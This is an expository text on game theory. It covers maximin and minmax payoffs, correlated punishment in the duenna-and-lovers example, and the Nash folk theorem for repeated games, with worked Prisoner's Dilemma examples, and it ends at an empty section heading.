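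People also depart from maximin when it agrees with equilibrium. Osborne describes an experiment that O'Neill published in 1987, in which 25 pairs of people played a zero-sum game 105 times for five cents a round. In the only equilibrium, which is also the pair of maximin strategies, each player chooses among four actions with probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. On average, the first players' frequencies were 0.221, 0.215, 0.203 and 0.362, and the second players' were 0.226, 0.179, 0.169 and 0.426. These are close to the equilibrium probabilities, but if everyone had been using the equilibrium strategy, the chance of deviations at least as large in the outcomes would have been less than one in a thousand. So a poor fit to equilibrium in an unprofitable game is not in itself evidence that players prefer some other principle.

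### Two cautious players can do better than any equilibrium

In unprofitable games, the maximin strategies match the equilibrium payoffs. Hargreaves Heap and Seven show that in some other games they do better. In this example, the column player has three actions:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| B | 3, 3 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |

Her maximin strategy is to play T with probability 1/3, which guarantees her 2/3. His is to play L, which guarantees him 1. If both use these strategies, each expects 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 3 = 7/3. The game has a single equilibrium, in which each player chooses each action half the time. It gives her 1.5 and him 2, so both do worse than if they had played their maximin strategies.

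This is consistent with the result that every equilibrium gives a player at least her maximin payoff, because that payoff is only what her maximin strategy earns in the worst case. Here the maximin payoffs are 2/3 and 1, well below the equilibrium payoffs of 1.5 and 2. Her maximin strategy earns 7/3 when he plays L, the column she likes best when she plays B. He would do better to switch to R, which would give him 8/3 and cut her payoff to 2/3. The maximin players do well because neither tries to exploit the other, much like two suspects who both stay quiet.

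If both players have only two actions, they cannot both do better with their maximin strategies than in every equilibrium. Suppose they did. Each would then get more than the guaranteed payoff, so each maximin strategy must give a higher payoff against one of the opponent's actions than against the other. Call her actions T and B and his L and R, labelled so that her maximin strategy does worse against R and his does worse against B. She must play T some of the time, or he would get only his guarantee. When he plays R, T must be at least as good for her as B, because otherwise she could raise her guarantee by playing B slightly more often. By the same argument, when she plays B, L must be at least as good for him as R.

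If neither player wants to switch when she plays T and he plays L, then T and L form an equilibrium. If she prefers B when he plays L, then B and L form an equilibrium, because L is a best reply to B. If he prefers R when she plays T, then T and R form an equilibrium, because T is a best reply to R. In each case, at least one player gets at least as much as the maximin strategies give, which contradicts the assumption.

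If either player has a third action, the result does not depend on carefully chosen payoffs. We can treat a game with m actions for one player and n for the other as a list of 2mn payoffs (twelve in the example above). Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that the games in which some pair of maximin strategies gives both players more than every equilibrium include an open set exactly when both players have at least two actions and at least one has three or more. "Open" means that any small enough change to the payoffs of a game in the set still leaves both players better off with some pair of maximin strategies than in any equilibrium.

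The result does not show that maximin usually wins. The opposite ranking also holds on an open set, and two actions each are enough for it:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |
| B | 2, 1 | 2, 3 |

If both players use their maximin strategies, T and R, each gets 3, while the only equilibrium, T and L, gives each 5. But Hargreaves Heap and Seven find that across all symmetric games with three actions per player and payoffs that only rank the outcomes, neither maximin nor equilibrium play does better on balance.

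They are interested in these comparisons because of an argument, which they trace to Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, that people who do not maximise will earn less and gradually disappear. Their counterexample is a symmetric game with these payoffs for the row player:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| y | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| z | 8 | 4 | 3 |

The maximin strategy is to play y with probability 5/8 and z with probability 3/8. In the only equilibrium, both players play x with probability 1/2 and y and z with probability 1/4 each. When two equilibrium players meet, each expects 5.75, and when two maximin players meet, each expects 6.125. When a maximin player meets an equilibrium player, the maximin player expects 5.75 and the equilibrium player 5.625. So if players of both kinds meet at random, the maximin players earn more on average, whatever their share of the population.

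This depends on there being only two kinds of player. Someone who always played y would get 7.625 against a maximin player, so such players could spread through a maximin population. But meeting them would not hurt the maximin players, who would get 6.5 each time.

The ranking can also change while the players' incentives stay the same. In a variant of this game, z is the maximin action and guarantees 4, the equilibrium pays 5.25, and two players who choose z get 6 each. Suppose we add 1 to each player's payoff whenever the other plays y and subtract 1 whenever the other plays z. Best replies stay the same, as they did when we added 3 to a column in the first section. The equilibrium payoff and the guarantee don't change either, but two players who choose z now get 5 each, which is less than the equilibrium pays. How well two cautious players do depends largely on whether the cautious action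 happens to benefit the other player, which neither considers when choosing it.

### Optimin

Ismail (2020), in *One for all, all for one*, proposes a middle way. A maximin player guards against everything her opponent could do, including moves that would hurt him badly. Ismail's players assume that nobody will harm himself in order to harm someone else. Consider this game, in which the players use only pure strategies:

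| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 100, 100 | 100, 105 | 0, 0 |
| M | 105, 100 | 95, 95 | 0, 210 |
| B | 0, 0 | 210, 0 | 5, 5 |

Every action guarantees 0, so maximin does not favor any of them. The only equilibrium is B and R, which gives each player 5. Suppose instead that the players informally agree on T and L. He could gain by switching to C, but she would still get 100. Switching to R would leave her with nothing, but it would also lower his payoff by 100, so she ignores that possibility. She can therefore expect at least 100 from this agreement, and so can he. An agreement on M and C is less safe, because he could gain by switching to R, which would give her 0.

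To apply this test to an agreement, we find the lowest payoff each player could get by keeping to it while the others either keep to it or switch to something that pays them more. The agreement is an *optimin* if no other agreement raises one player's lowest payoff without reducing someone else's. Here the only optimin is T and L. In two-player zero-sum games, where hurting the opponent is the same as helping oneself, optimin gives the usual maximin strategies. The main result of Ismail's *Super-Nash Performance* (2025) is that for every Nash equilibrium, there is an optimin in which each player gets at least her equilibrium payoff, and would still get it if another player made a profitable switch.

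The guarantee covers only switches that pay when everyone else keeps to the agreement. If the players agree on T and L, each can gain 5 by breaking the agreement. If he expects her to play M instead, his best reply is R, which would give him 210. But if she plays T as agreed, both get nothing.

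## How low can the other players hold someone?

A maximin player guards against everything the others might do, because she doesn't know which of those things they will choose. Suppose instead that she knows their strategies and replies as well as she can. The lowest payoff to which they can then hold her is her *minmax payoff*:

min over α₋ᵢ of [ max over αᵢ of Uᵢ(αᵢ, α₋ᵢ) ].

As before, α₋ᵢ is a list of mixed strategies, one for each of the other players, who randomise independently. The formula has the same two operations as the maximin payoff, but in the opposite order because the order of commitment is reversed. For the maximin payoff, she commits to a strategy first and the others then do whatever is worst for her, whereas for the minmax payoff the others commit first and she replies. In both cases, whoever moves second knows the probabilities in the mixed strategies already committed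 to, but not which actions will be drawn.

A player's minmax payoff is never below her maximin payoff, however many players there are, because replying to the others' strategies cannot be worse for her than going first. Let m be her maximin strategy and let p be the strategies with which the others hold her to her minmax payoff. If she plays m against p, she gets at least her maximin payoff, because m guarantees it, and at most her minmax payoff, because no reply to p earns more.

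In Matching Pennies, if the players cannot randomise, the outcome depends on who commits first. Suppose one player wins a dollar when the coins match and loses a dollar otherwise. If she has to commit to heads or tails first, her opponent picks the other side and she loses, so her maximin payoff is −1. If he has to commit first, she copies him and wins, so her minmax payoff is 1. Sorin calls the difference between the two the duality gap. The gap disappears when both players can randomise, because she can guarantee herself an expected payoff of 0 by showing heads half the time, and he can stop her from expecting more than 0 by doing the same.

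Only the player who commits first needs to randomise, because someone replying to known probabilities can always do as well with a single action. Randomising can therefore raise the payoff a player can guarantee herself or lower the payoff the others can hold her to. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, point out that punishers can often hold a player to a lower payoff when they can use mixed strategies.

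### One opponent

With one opponent, a player's maximin and minimax payoffs are always equal. Von Neumann proved this for finite zero-sum games, but it holds in every finite two-player game because neither formula contains the opponent's payoffs. We can replace the opponent's payoffs with the negatives of the player's, which makes the game zero-sum without changing either number.

Nash's later theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium gives a short proof. Take an equilibrium of the new game. Because the game is zero-sum, her payoff in it equals her maximin payoff. She is replying as well as she can to her opponent's strategy, so this payoff is the most she can get against that strategy and is at least her minmax payoff. Her minmax payoff is therefore no higher than her maximin payoff. We already know it is no lower, so the two are equal.

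In chicken, for example, the worst the other driver can do to a player is go straight. Her best reply is to yield, which gives her 1, and 1 is also the least she can get by yielding.

### Two opponents

Now suppose that player 1 has two opponents, who each choose 0 or 1. Her action A pays 1 unless both of them choose 0, and her action B pays 1 unless both choose 1:

| | Both choose 0 | They choose differently | Both choose 1 |
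|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Gossner and Hörner (2006), in *When is the individually rational payoff in a repeated game equal to…*, tell a story that fits this game. Two lovers hope to meet either on a bridge (0) or at a cottage (1), and a duenna, or chaperone, can watch only one place. They meet only if both go to the place she is not watching. Her action A is to watch the cottage, and B is to watch the bridge.

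Suppose the duenna watches the cottage with probability p. She gets 1 − p if both lovers go to the bridge, p if both go to the cottage, and 1 if they go to different places. The smallest of these is largest at p = 1/2, so her maximin payoff is 1/2.

To find her minmax payoff, suppose the lovers independently go to the bridge with probabilities x and y. Both are there with probability xy, and both are at the cottage with probability (1 − x)(1 − y). Watching the cottage gives her 1 − xy, and watching the bridge gives her 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). She picks the better of the two, so the lovers want the smaller of xy and (1 − x)(1 − y) to be as large as possible. The product of these two numbers is x(1 − x) × y(1 − y), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The smaller one therefore cannot exceed 1/4, and it equals 1/4 when x = y = 1/2, so her minmax payoff is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

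The lovers' problem is that they go to different places half the time. If they could secretly toss one coin and both follow it, they would always go to the same place. The duenna would then be right only half the time whichever place she watched, so her payoff would be 1/2. They cannot hold her any lower, because she can guarantee herself 1/2 by tossing a coin.

A player's *correlated minmax payoff* is the lowest payoff the others can hold her to when they coordinate their randomising without her seeing it. It always equals her maximin payoff, as Bavly and Peretz (2019) note in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*. Players who can coordinate perfectly are in effect a single opponent who chooses among all combinations of their actions, so von Neumann's theorem applies. Her maximin payoff is the same against this single opponent, because the worst case for any strategy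 of hers is some combination of the others' actions.

The theorem fails for independent opponents because they cannot average two punishments. A single opponent can toss a coin to choose between two strategies. The lovers can both go to the bridge or both to the cottage, but without a shared coin they cannot do each half the time. Partial coordination gives payoffs in between. If the lovers go to the same place with probability s, and the two places are equally likely, the duenna gets 1 − s/2. That is 3/4 when s is 1/2, 5/8 when s is 3/4, and 1/2 when they always match.

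### A higher floor for Nash equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, players randomise independently and each plays a best response to the others' strategies. A player's payoff is therefore the most she can get against those strategies. Her minmax payoff is the smallest value this maximum can take when the others randomise independently, so every Nash equilibrium gives her at least that much.

This bound equals the earlier one with two players but can be stronger with more. For example, the duenna gets at least 3/4 in every equilibrium, although she can guarantee only 1/2. Suppose the lovers care only about meeting. In one equilibrium, all three choose at random with equal probabilities, and she gets exactly 3/4. In another, both lovers go to the cottage while she watches it, and she gets 1. Neither lover can gain by going to the bridge alone.

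The stronger bound does not extend to correlated equilibria. Suppose a coin toss determines where the lovers should go, only they learn the result, and the duenna chooses at random. A lover sent to the bridge knows the other will be there, so going there gives a half chance of meeting and going to the cottage gives none. The duenna gets 1/2 whichever place she watches. This is a correlated equilibrium in which she gets her maximin payoff of 1/2, which is less than her minmax payoff of 3/4.

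### Individually rational payoffs

Folk theorems use the minmax payoff as the lower bound for two reasons. First, if everybody sees all past actions, no Nash equilibrium of the repeated game can give a player less. Whatever has happened so far, she can work out the probabilities with which each of the others will choose their next actions. Given what she has seen, these choices are independent, so her best reply earns at least her minmax payoff in that period. If she replies this way in every period, her average payoff is at least as high. Second, the others can hold her to this payoff, and doing so is the harshest threat they have.

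It would not help the lovers to agree to meet each day wherever the first lover went on the first day. Their choices would match from the second day on, but the duenna would also have seen where the first lover went. A coin toss that all three could see would not help either. A folk theorem that used 1/2 as the floor would wrongly imply that the duenna could get 0.6 in an equilibrium.

A payoff profile, which lists a payoff for every player, is *individually rational* if it gives each player at least her minmax payoff. It is *strictly* individually rational if it gives each of them more. The phrase "individually rational" suggests a payoff that a sensible person would not refuse, but what she should refuse depends on what the others could do to her. For the duenna, there are three possible answers even if the game is played only once:

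| How the lovers can choose | Lowest payoff to which they can hold the duenna |
|---|---|
| Each goes to a definite place | 1 |
| Each randomises independently | 3/4 |
| They share a secret coin | 1/2 |

Papers define this payoff differently. Fudenberg and Maskin call the minmax payoff a player's "reservation value" and use "individually rational" only for profiles that give every player strictly more. They mention that in games with three or more players, the others might push someone lower by using a hidden correlating device, but they rule this out, as most work on repeated games did. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) defines a player's "minimax value" as what he can guarantee himself when the others are trying to hurt him and may correlate their punishment. The duenna's value is 1/2 by that definition and 3/4 by Fudenberg and Maskin's. For Gossner and Hörner, the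 "individually rational payoff" is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player in the *repeated* game, which need not be any of the numbers in the table.

### Keeping a secret from the player being punished

In Gossner and Hörner's repeated games, players may receive only signals of what the others did. Each day, the lovers can still hold the duenna to 3/4 by randomising independently, and she can secure 1/2 by tossing a coin. The lowest payoff they can hold her to is therefore between 1/2 and 3/4, depending on whether they know something she does not.

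Suppose that after each day everyone learns whether the lovers went to the same place, but the duenna does not learn which place it was or whether they met. When the lovers match, each knows where the other went. In Gossner and Hörner's example, the lovers choose at random on odd days. On even days they return to the previous day's place if they matched, and otherwise choose at random again. They meet with probability 1/4 on odd days. On even days the probability is 1/2 after a match and 1/4 after a mismatch, or 3/8 on average. Gossner and Hörner give this even-day average as the payoff from the whole plan, but the average over all days is 5/16, which leaves the duenna with 11/16, still less than 3/4.

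A simpler plan does better. The lovers choose at random until they first match, and then return to that place every day. From then on the duenna hears every day that they matched, so she never finds out which place they chose, and they meet half the time. Let V be the lovers' average payoff. With probability 1/2 they match on the first day and expect 1/2 from that day on. Otherwise they get nothing that day and start again, so V = 1/4 + δV/2, which gives V = 1/(4 − 2δ). When δ is 0.9, the duenna gets about 0.55, and as δ approaches 1 her payoff falls towards 1/2.

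In another of Gossner and Hörner's examples, she sees everything the lovers do, and they can still hold her to 1/2 after the first day. The lovers see each other's choices too, but their reports of where she went are pure noise, and both of them get the same report. They can use this noise as a shared coin by going wherever the latest report mentions. In a third example, each player's signal of what the others did is almost always right, but the lovers' signals also contain a hidden detail that is nearly always the same for both of them. That is enough to push her payoff close to 1/2 if the players are patient.

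The duenna is protected because, given everything she has observed, learning what one lover knows would not help her predict what the other knows. Gossner and Hörner prove that if this is true of every player's opponents, whatever strategies the players use, nobody can be held below their minmax payoff. She is also protected if the condition holds only when she ignores some of what she knows. For example, each lover might toss a private coin, with the duenna learning only whether the two coins match. Given that information, one coin's result determines the other's. But if she ignores it, she faces two independent coins and can get at least her minmax payoff. Since she is free to ignore the information, having it cannot make her worse off.

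A converse holds for games played once after the players receive private signals. If a player cannot make the others' signals independent by ignoring part of her own, the others can hold her below her minmax payoff in some game. In the published version, *When is the lowest equilibrium payoff in a repeated game equal to…* (2010), Gossner and Hörner also characterise the signals for which a player's lowest equilibrium payoff in the repeated game equals her minmax payoff, whatever the stage game's payoffs.

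Small amounts of shared private information can accumulate. Suppose that every day the lovers privately see the same light, which is red with a small probability ε and green otherwise. One day's light is too predictable to serve as a fair coin, but after many days they can count the reds, and whether the count is above its expected value is almost a fair coin toss. If it is, they go to the cottage every day from then on, and otherwise to the bridge. If the duenna receives no signals, sufficiently patient lovers can hold her payoff close to 1/2 this way, however small ε is. If her signals let her tell the lovers' actions apart statistically, she will eventually notice that they always go to the same place. Gossner and Hörner show that in that case small departures from independence lower her payoff only slightly, however patient the players are.

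Past play can also supply the secret. Gossner and Tomala studied a team whose members see one another's actions exactly while their opponent sees them only through noise. The team can later use what the noise hides from the opponent as shared randomness to coordinate. The amount hidden limits how often and how closely they can do so. Gossner and Tomala assumed that the team could also see the opponent's noisy signal. Valizadeh and Gohari (2017), in *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy*, proved that the team can do just as well without seeing it.

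A player may forget past actions even when everyone sees them. Bavly and Peretz consider players whose strategies can depend only on a fixed number of recent periods. The lovers can follow a cycle of matched choices that is too long for the duenna to remember, so each day's choice looks to her like the toss of a secret coin. She can respond by recording information about their past choices in her own actions, which she also remembers, but the lovers see those actions too and may learn from them.

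Bavly and Peretz prove that a player with a much longer memory than the others can still secure almost her minmax payoff. In a game with the duenna's payoffs and two actions for each player, if her memory is a thousand times as long as either lover's, she loses at most about 0.09 and so gets at least about 0.66, apart from an error that vanishes as all the memories grow. But Peretz had earlier shown that, however many times longer a player's memory is than the others', there are games in which they can hold her close to her correlated minmax payoff.

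## Which payoffs can a Nash equilibrium of an endlessly repeated game give?

When two suspects play the game once, both fink and each gets 1. If they repeat it forever, each can base today's choice on what the other did before, and mutual silence and many other arrangements can become equilibria. Which ones can depends on the payoffs the game allows, the lowest payoff a player would accept, and how much the players care about the future.

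### The payoffs the game allows

The four outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma give the suspects (2, 2), (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), with her payoff first. They can average these payoffs by switching between outcomes over time. Suppose they alternate between a period in which both stay quiet and a period in which only he finks. She gets 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, while he gets 2, 3, 2, 3 and so on, so the plain averages are 1 and 2.5. Early periods count for a little more, so at δ = 0.9 the discounted averages are 1.05 and 2.47. These approach 1 and 2.5 as δ approaches 1.

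A *feasible payoff profile* is any weighted average of the payoff profiles of the game's outcomes. If we plot one player's payoff against the other's, the feasible profiles of the Prisoner's Dilemma fill a parallelogram whose corners are the four outcomes. Osborne warns that the name is a little misleading, since players generally cannot reach these profiles in a single play. But when the players share a discount factor δ, their average payoffs in the repeated game always form a feasible profile. This is because an average payoff is a weighted average of one-period payoffs, with weights 1 − δ, (1 − δ)δ, (1 − δ)δ² and so on, which add up to 1.

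Each suspect's minmax payoff is 1, because the harshest thing a partner can do is fink. Removing every profile that gives either suspect less than 1 leaves a four-sided region with corners (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5), which has half the area of the parallelogram. If the suspects play only once, (1, 1) is the only equilibrium payoff profile in this region.

### Nobody gets less than her minmax payoff

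At any discount factor, no Nash equilibrium of the repeated game gives a player less than her minmax payoff m, because she can earn at least m in every period by choosing her best reply to the others' current play. The others may punish her later for these replies, but she can still earn at least m by choosing her best reply to the punishment.

### A threat that lasts for ever

The second half of the *Nash folk theorem* is a partial converse. For any feasible payoff profile that gives every player more than her minmax payoff, if the players are patient enough, some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game gives them exactly those average payoffs.

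The simplest case is a payoff profile that the players get from one list of actions, such as mutual silence. Each player takes her action on the list in every period. If one player departs from it alone, the others hold her to her minmax payoff in every later period. If two or more depart in the same period, the players ignore it, since a Nash equilibrium only requires that no one gains by changing strategy alone.

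Let v be a player's payoff from the agreed actions, and d the most she can get in a single period by departing from them while the others keep to theirs. If she departs, she gets at most d in that period and at most m in every later one. Her average payoff from then on is at most (1 − δ)d + δm, compared with v if she keeps to the agreement. She has no reason to depart if v ≥ (1 − δ)d + δm, which we can rearrange as

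δ ≥ (d − v)/(d − m).

The future looks the same from every period, so the same condition covers departures at any date. Because v is greater than m, the right-hand side is less than 1, and the condition holds if players are patient enough. Each player has her own d, v and m, and δ has to satisfy the condition for every player.

For mutual silence, d = 3, v = 2 and m = 1, so δ must be at least 1/2. A suspect who finks gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later period. At δ = 1/2, the discounted losses are 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, exactly the gain. A discount factor of 1/2 corresponds to an interest rate of 100 per cent per period, so people who meet every month need very little patience to sustain silence.

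The formula also shows why large cartels are fragile. Suppose that n firms with the same costs sell the same product at the monopoly price and share the profit equally. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes almost the whole profit for one period, but the others can then sell at cost, so that it earns nothing from then on. If the whole profit is 1, then d = 1, v = 1/n and m = 0, so δ must be at least 1 − 1/n, which is 1/2 for two firms and 0.9 for ten.

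No other threat could sustain the same actions among less patient players, because a player who departs can always take d at once and then secure at least m. If the players are a little more patient, the punishment need not last forever. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the losses from a punishment of k periods are worth δ + δ² + … + δᵏ, which must be at least 1 to deter a departure. Osborne calculates that one period of punishment is never enough, two are enough when δ is at least 0.62, and three when it is at least 0.55. If δ is at least 1/2, it is also an equilibrium for both players to use *tit-for-tat*, the strategy of starting quiet and then copying the other player's last action.

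Osborne's proof of the general theorem uses punishers who choose definite actions. The threat is stronger if they can randomise. In the concert game, a punisher who always goes to the composer the other player likes less holds her to a payoff of 1, but by randomising he can hold her to 2/3. Lowering the floor from 1 to 2/3 more than doubles the region of payoff profiles above it.

The theorem says nothing about whether the punishers would want to carry out the threat, because in equilibrium nobody ever tests it.

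### Too little patience

Below δ = 1/2, the suspects can sustain only finking in every period. Fudenberg and Maskin use a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same threshold to show that the set of equilibria can grow suddenly, with many new ones appearing at δ = 1/2.

A short argument shows why. With our payoffs, staying quiet always lowers a suspect's own payoff by 1 and raises her partner's by 2, whatever the partner does. So each suspect who stays quiet raises the sum of the two payoffs by 1. Let S be the value, at the start of some period, of everything the two will get above 1 each per period from then on, and let S′ be the same quantity one period later. If q of them stay quiet in this period, then S = q + δS′. A suspect who stays quiet gives up 1 now, so in equilibrium she must expect later payoffs worth at least 1 today beyond what she could secure anyway. Hence δS′ ≥ q, and so S ≤ 2δS′.

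If δ is less than 1/2 and S is positive, then S′ must be larger than S by a fixed factor, the next period's value must be larger again by the same factor, and so on without end. This is impossible, because the suspects together never get more than 4 in a period. So S must be zero, which means nobody ever stays quiet. If the suspects randomise, the same argument applies to expected values.

### An unequal bargain

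Suppose he has the stronger bargaining position, and the suspects agree that both will stay quiet in three of every four periods and only he will fink in the other. She then averages 1.5 per period and he averages 2.25. Each does better than if both always finked.

If they simply repeat this four-period cycle, with permanent finking as the threat, she is the one who needs patience. Her worst moment is the third quiet period. If she finks then, she gets 3, which is 2 above the floor, and nothing above it afterwards. If she goes on, her payoffs relative to the floor are 1, −1, 1, 1, and then the same again. The second stream is worth at least as much as the first if

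(1 − δ + δ² + δ³)/(1 − δ⁴) ≥ 2,

which requires δ to be at least about 0.77. He needs only about 0.47.

The cycle gives the target only approximately. At δ = 0.8 the average payoffs are 1.65 and 2.17, because the second player's good period comes last. At δ = 0.99 they are 1.51 and 2.25. This is why Osborne states the theorem for equilibria whose payoffs are as close as we like to the target. Fudenberg and Maskin qualify their result in the same way for players who can only approximate a mixture by switching between outcomes.

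Players can hit the target exactly with *public randomisation*. Benoît and Krishna's *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (1998) describes a device, visible to everyone, that picks one of several lists of actions, each with a fixed probability. Everyone knows which list came up, so they notice if a player doesn't play her part. Unlike the lovers' secret coin, the device does not help anyone push a player below her minmax payoff.

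In our example, the device can tell both suspects to stay quiet with probability 3/4, and him alone to fink with probability 1/4, afresh in every period. She would gain 1 by finking whenever it tells her to stay quiet, and she would lose an expected 0.5 in every later period. More generally, if g is the most a player can gain in any one period and v is her expected payoff, the condition is

δ ≥ g/(g + v − m).

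If there is only one list of actions, g is d − v and this is the earlier formula. Here it gives 1/(1 + 0.5), or 2/3.

The suspects can be even less patient if the period in which only he finks comes first. Suppose that δ is exactly 1/2 and that he finks in the first period while she stays quiet, after which both stay quiet for ever. She gets 0 now and 2 in every later period, an average of 1. She would also average 1 if she finked in the first period, so she has no reason to. He averages 2.5. If they toss a coin before the first period to choose between this plan and always staying quiet, she expects (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 and he expects (2.5 + 2)/2 = 2.25.

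| Plan | Average payoffs | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a cycle of four periods | close to 1.5 and 2.25 if δ is close to 1 | δ ≥ 0.77 |
| Draw at random in every period | exactly 1.5 and 2.25 | δ ≥ 0.67 |
| Toss a coin once, with his finking first | exactly 1.5 and 2.25 | δ = 0.5 |

The last plan extends to higher discount factors. He finks and she stays quiet in the first period. Before each later period, a public random draw determines whether they both switch to staying silent forever, which happens with probability 1/δ − 1, or repeat the first period. Her average payoff V satisfies V = δ[2(1/δ − 1) + (2 − 1/δ)V], so V = 1, the same as she would get by finking. His average payoff is 2.5.

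So at every δ of 1/2 or more, all four corners of the region above the floor are equilibrium payoffs. Permanent finking gives (1, 1), permanent silence gives (2, 2), this plan gives (1, 2.5), and the same plan with the roles swapped gives (2.5, 1). Drawing one of the four plans at random at the start can give any weighted average of the corners, and so every profile in the region. The suspects in this game therefore don't have to be almost perfectly patient to sustain everything that the first half of the theorem allows, because a δ of 1/2 is enough. Below 1/2, they can sustain only (1, 1).

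### Doing without the public draw

Theorists would like to drop the public randomization device, since it isn't obvious that every group of players has one. Players without one could talk and build a joint lottery, but Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019) point out in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization* that antitrust rules may forbid firms to communicate this way.

Patient players can reach every feasible payoff profile exactly by choosing the right sequence of outcomes, a result that theorists call Sorin's lemma. Suppose δ = 0.8, so that each period carries 20 per cent of the combined weight of itself and all later periods, and the target is 75 per cent mutual silence and 25 per cent finking by him. If both stay quiet in the first period, they use up 20 of the 75 points of silence. The remaining 80 points consist of 55 of silence and 25 of finking, a mixture of 69 and 31 per cent. If they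 always choose whichever outcome has the larger share of what is left, they will never run out of either.

But this sequence is not an equilibrium. The first four periods are all silent, which leaves a mixture with only 39 per cent silence from the fifth period on. She would average 0.78 from then on, less than she could get by finking for ever. So although the average over the whole game is right, she would do better to break the agreement at that point.

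A different order solves the problem. He finks whenever finking must make up at least 20 per cent of what remains, and otherwise both stay quiet. He therefore finks in periods 1, 8 and 16, and at similar intervals after that. Her average payoff from any period on is never below 1.5. Finking would give her at most 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.4, so she keeps to the plan. His average payoff is never below 2, so he keeps to it too. She gets exactly 1.5 and he gets exactly 2.25, without any device.

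Dasgupta and Ghosh build their proof on this idea. They call a set of payoff profiles *self-accessible* if, from any profile in it, the players can choose an outcome now that leaves them with another profile in the set for the future. In the example, the set is the line from (1.5, 2.25) to (2, 2). They show that, when players discount equally, small enough balls strictly inside the region above the floor are self-accessible for all discount factors above a number one can calculate. Fudenberg and Maskin had already proved the folk theorem without public randomisation in 1991, but without showing how patient the players must be.

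The device does matter at a given level of patience. Dasgupta and Ghosh, citing Yamamoto, report that without it the set of equilibrium payoffs can have gaps, and some payoffs can stop being possible in equilibrium when players become more patient.

The order of the payoffs also matters, even if the average is high enough. In Osborne's example, both suspects stay quiet in the first period and fink for ever after. Each averages 2 − δ, which is above the floor, but no equilibrium produces this path, because a suspect who finks in the first period gets 3 instead of 2 and has nothing to lose later. If both instead fink in the first period and stay quiet for ever after, an equilibrium can produce the path whenever δ is at least 1/2, because each suspect then has future payoffs of 2 to lose.

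### Payoffs exactly on the floor

The theorem guarantees an equilibrium only for profiles that give every player strictly more than her minmax payoff. If a player's payoff v equals her minmax payoff m, the formula requires δ ≥ 1 unless she has no profitable departure, because the others cannot push her payoff any lower. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the suspects could still reach (1, 2.5) by putting the rounds with low payoffs for the suspect who gets 1 first, but this does not work in general.

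Forges, Mertens and Neyman (1986), in *A counterexample to the folk theorem with discounting*, showed that the set of equilibrium payoffs need not approach the full set of feasible, individually rational payoffs as players become more patient, even if every player observes all past actions. This can happen when two people play Matching Pennies for a dollar in every period and a third person, who does nothing, receives a dollar from outside whenever both coins show heads.

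The two players' payoffs always add up to zero, and each can secure 0, so both get exactly 0 in every individually rational profile. The bystander can get anything from 0 to 1/2. For example, if the players alternate between both playing heads and mismatching, they take turns winning, and the bystander gets a dollar every other period.

However, this is not an equilibrium. Both players get exactly 0 from every period on, so neither has any future payoff to lose. Whoever is due to lose in the current period will show the other side of her coin instead. Neither has a profitable change only if both choose heads half the time in every period. The bystander then gets 1/4 at every discount factor below 1, although the bystander's feasible, individually rational payoffs run from 0 to 1/2. If the players cared only about their long-run averages, a single win would not change their payoffs, and the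 whole range would be possible.

The problem arises because no feasible profile gives both players more than the floor. If some feasible profile gives every player more, the players can mix a little of it into any profile on the floor and stay as close to that profile as they like.

### Players who are not equally patient

So far the players have shared a discount factor. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, show that if two players discount differently, both can gain by trading payoffs across time. The less patient player takes her good periods first, and the more patient one takes his later. This moves their payoffs outside the parallelogram.

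Suppose that her discount factor is 0.9 and his is 0.999. For the first thirty periods she finks while he stays quiet. After that, they follow a public random draw in each period. With probability 0.6 both stay quiet, and with probability 0.4 he alone finks, so her expected payoff is 1.2 and his is 2.4. As before, they fink for ever if anyone departs from the plan. The first thirty periods carry about 96 per cent of the total weight for her and about 3 per cent for him. Her average payoff is 2.92 and his is 2.33, so both do better than under permanent silence. Their average payoffs add up to more than 5, although their payoffs in any single period add up to at most 4.

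This plan is an equilibrium. He accepts getting nothing for thirty periods because he cares so much about what follows. Afterwards she still gets 1.2, which is just enough at her discount factor, since it must be at least 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 0.83.

If he instead finked in every period after the thirtieth while she stayed quiet, their average payoffs would be 2.87 and 2.91, almost the most that either can get in any period. But after the thirtieth period she would expect 0 for ever, so she would fink. Although her average payoff viewed from the start is far above her floor, no equilibrium can give it to her in this way. Lehrer and Pauzner find that many such trades fail however patient the players are, so the equilibrium payoffs may not approach the whole set of feasible, individually rational profiles of the repeated game.

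Each player needs an average payoff of at least her minmax payoff from every period on. Sugaya (2015), in *Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs*, calls payoff profiles that meet this condition sequentially individually rational. He explains that in Lehrer and Pauzner's two-player games, the equilibrium payoffs approach the set of these profiles as both players become more patient while their relative patience stays fixed. Chen and Takahashi later extended this to more players.

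Dasgupta and Ghosh drop the public device here too. They show that, if we ignore incentives, suitable discount factors let all players come close to their highest stage-game payoffs at once, which would mean 3 for both in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They also work out which of these payoff profiles players can sustain when incentives are taken into account. Like the example above, their strategies have a finite stretch of trading followed by an endless phase inside the ordinary region above the floor. Kochov and Song (2023), in *Intertemporal Hedging and Trade in Repeated Games with Recursive Utility*, find that similar trades can arise when a player's impatience depends on how much she consumes, or when players care about how risk is spread over time.

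### Why it is called a folk theorem

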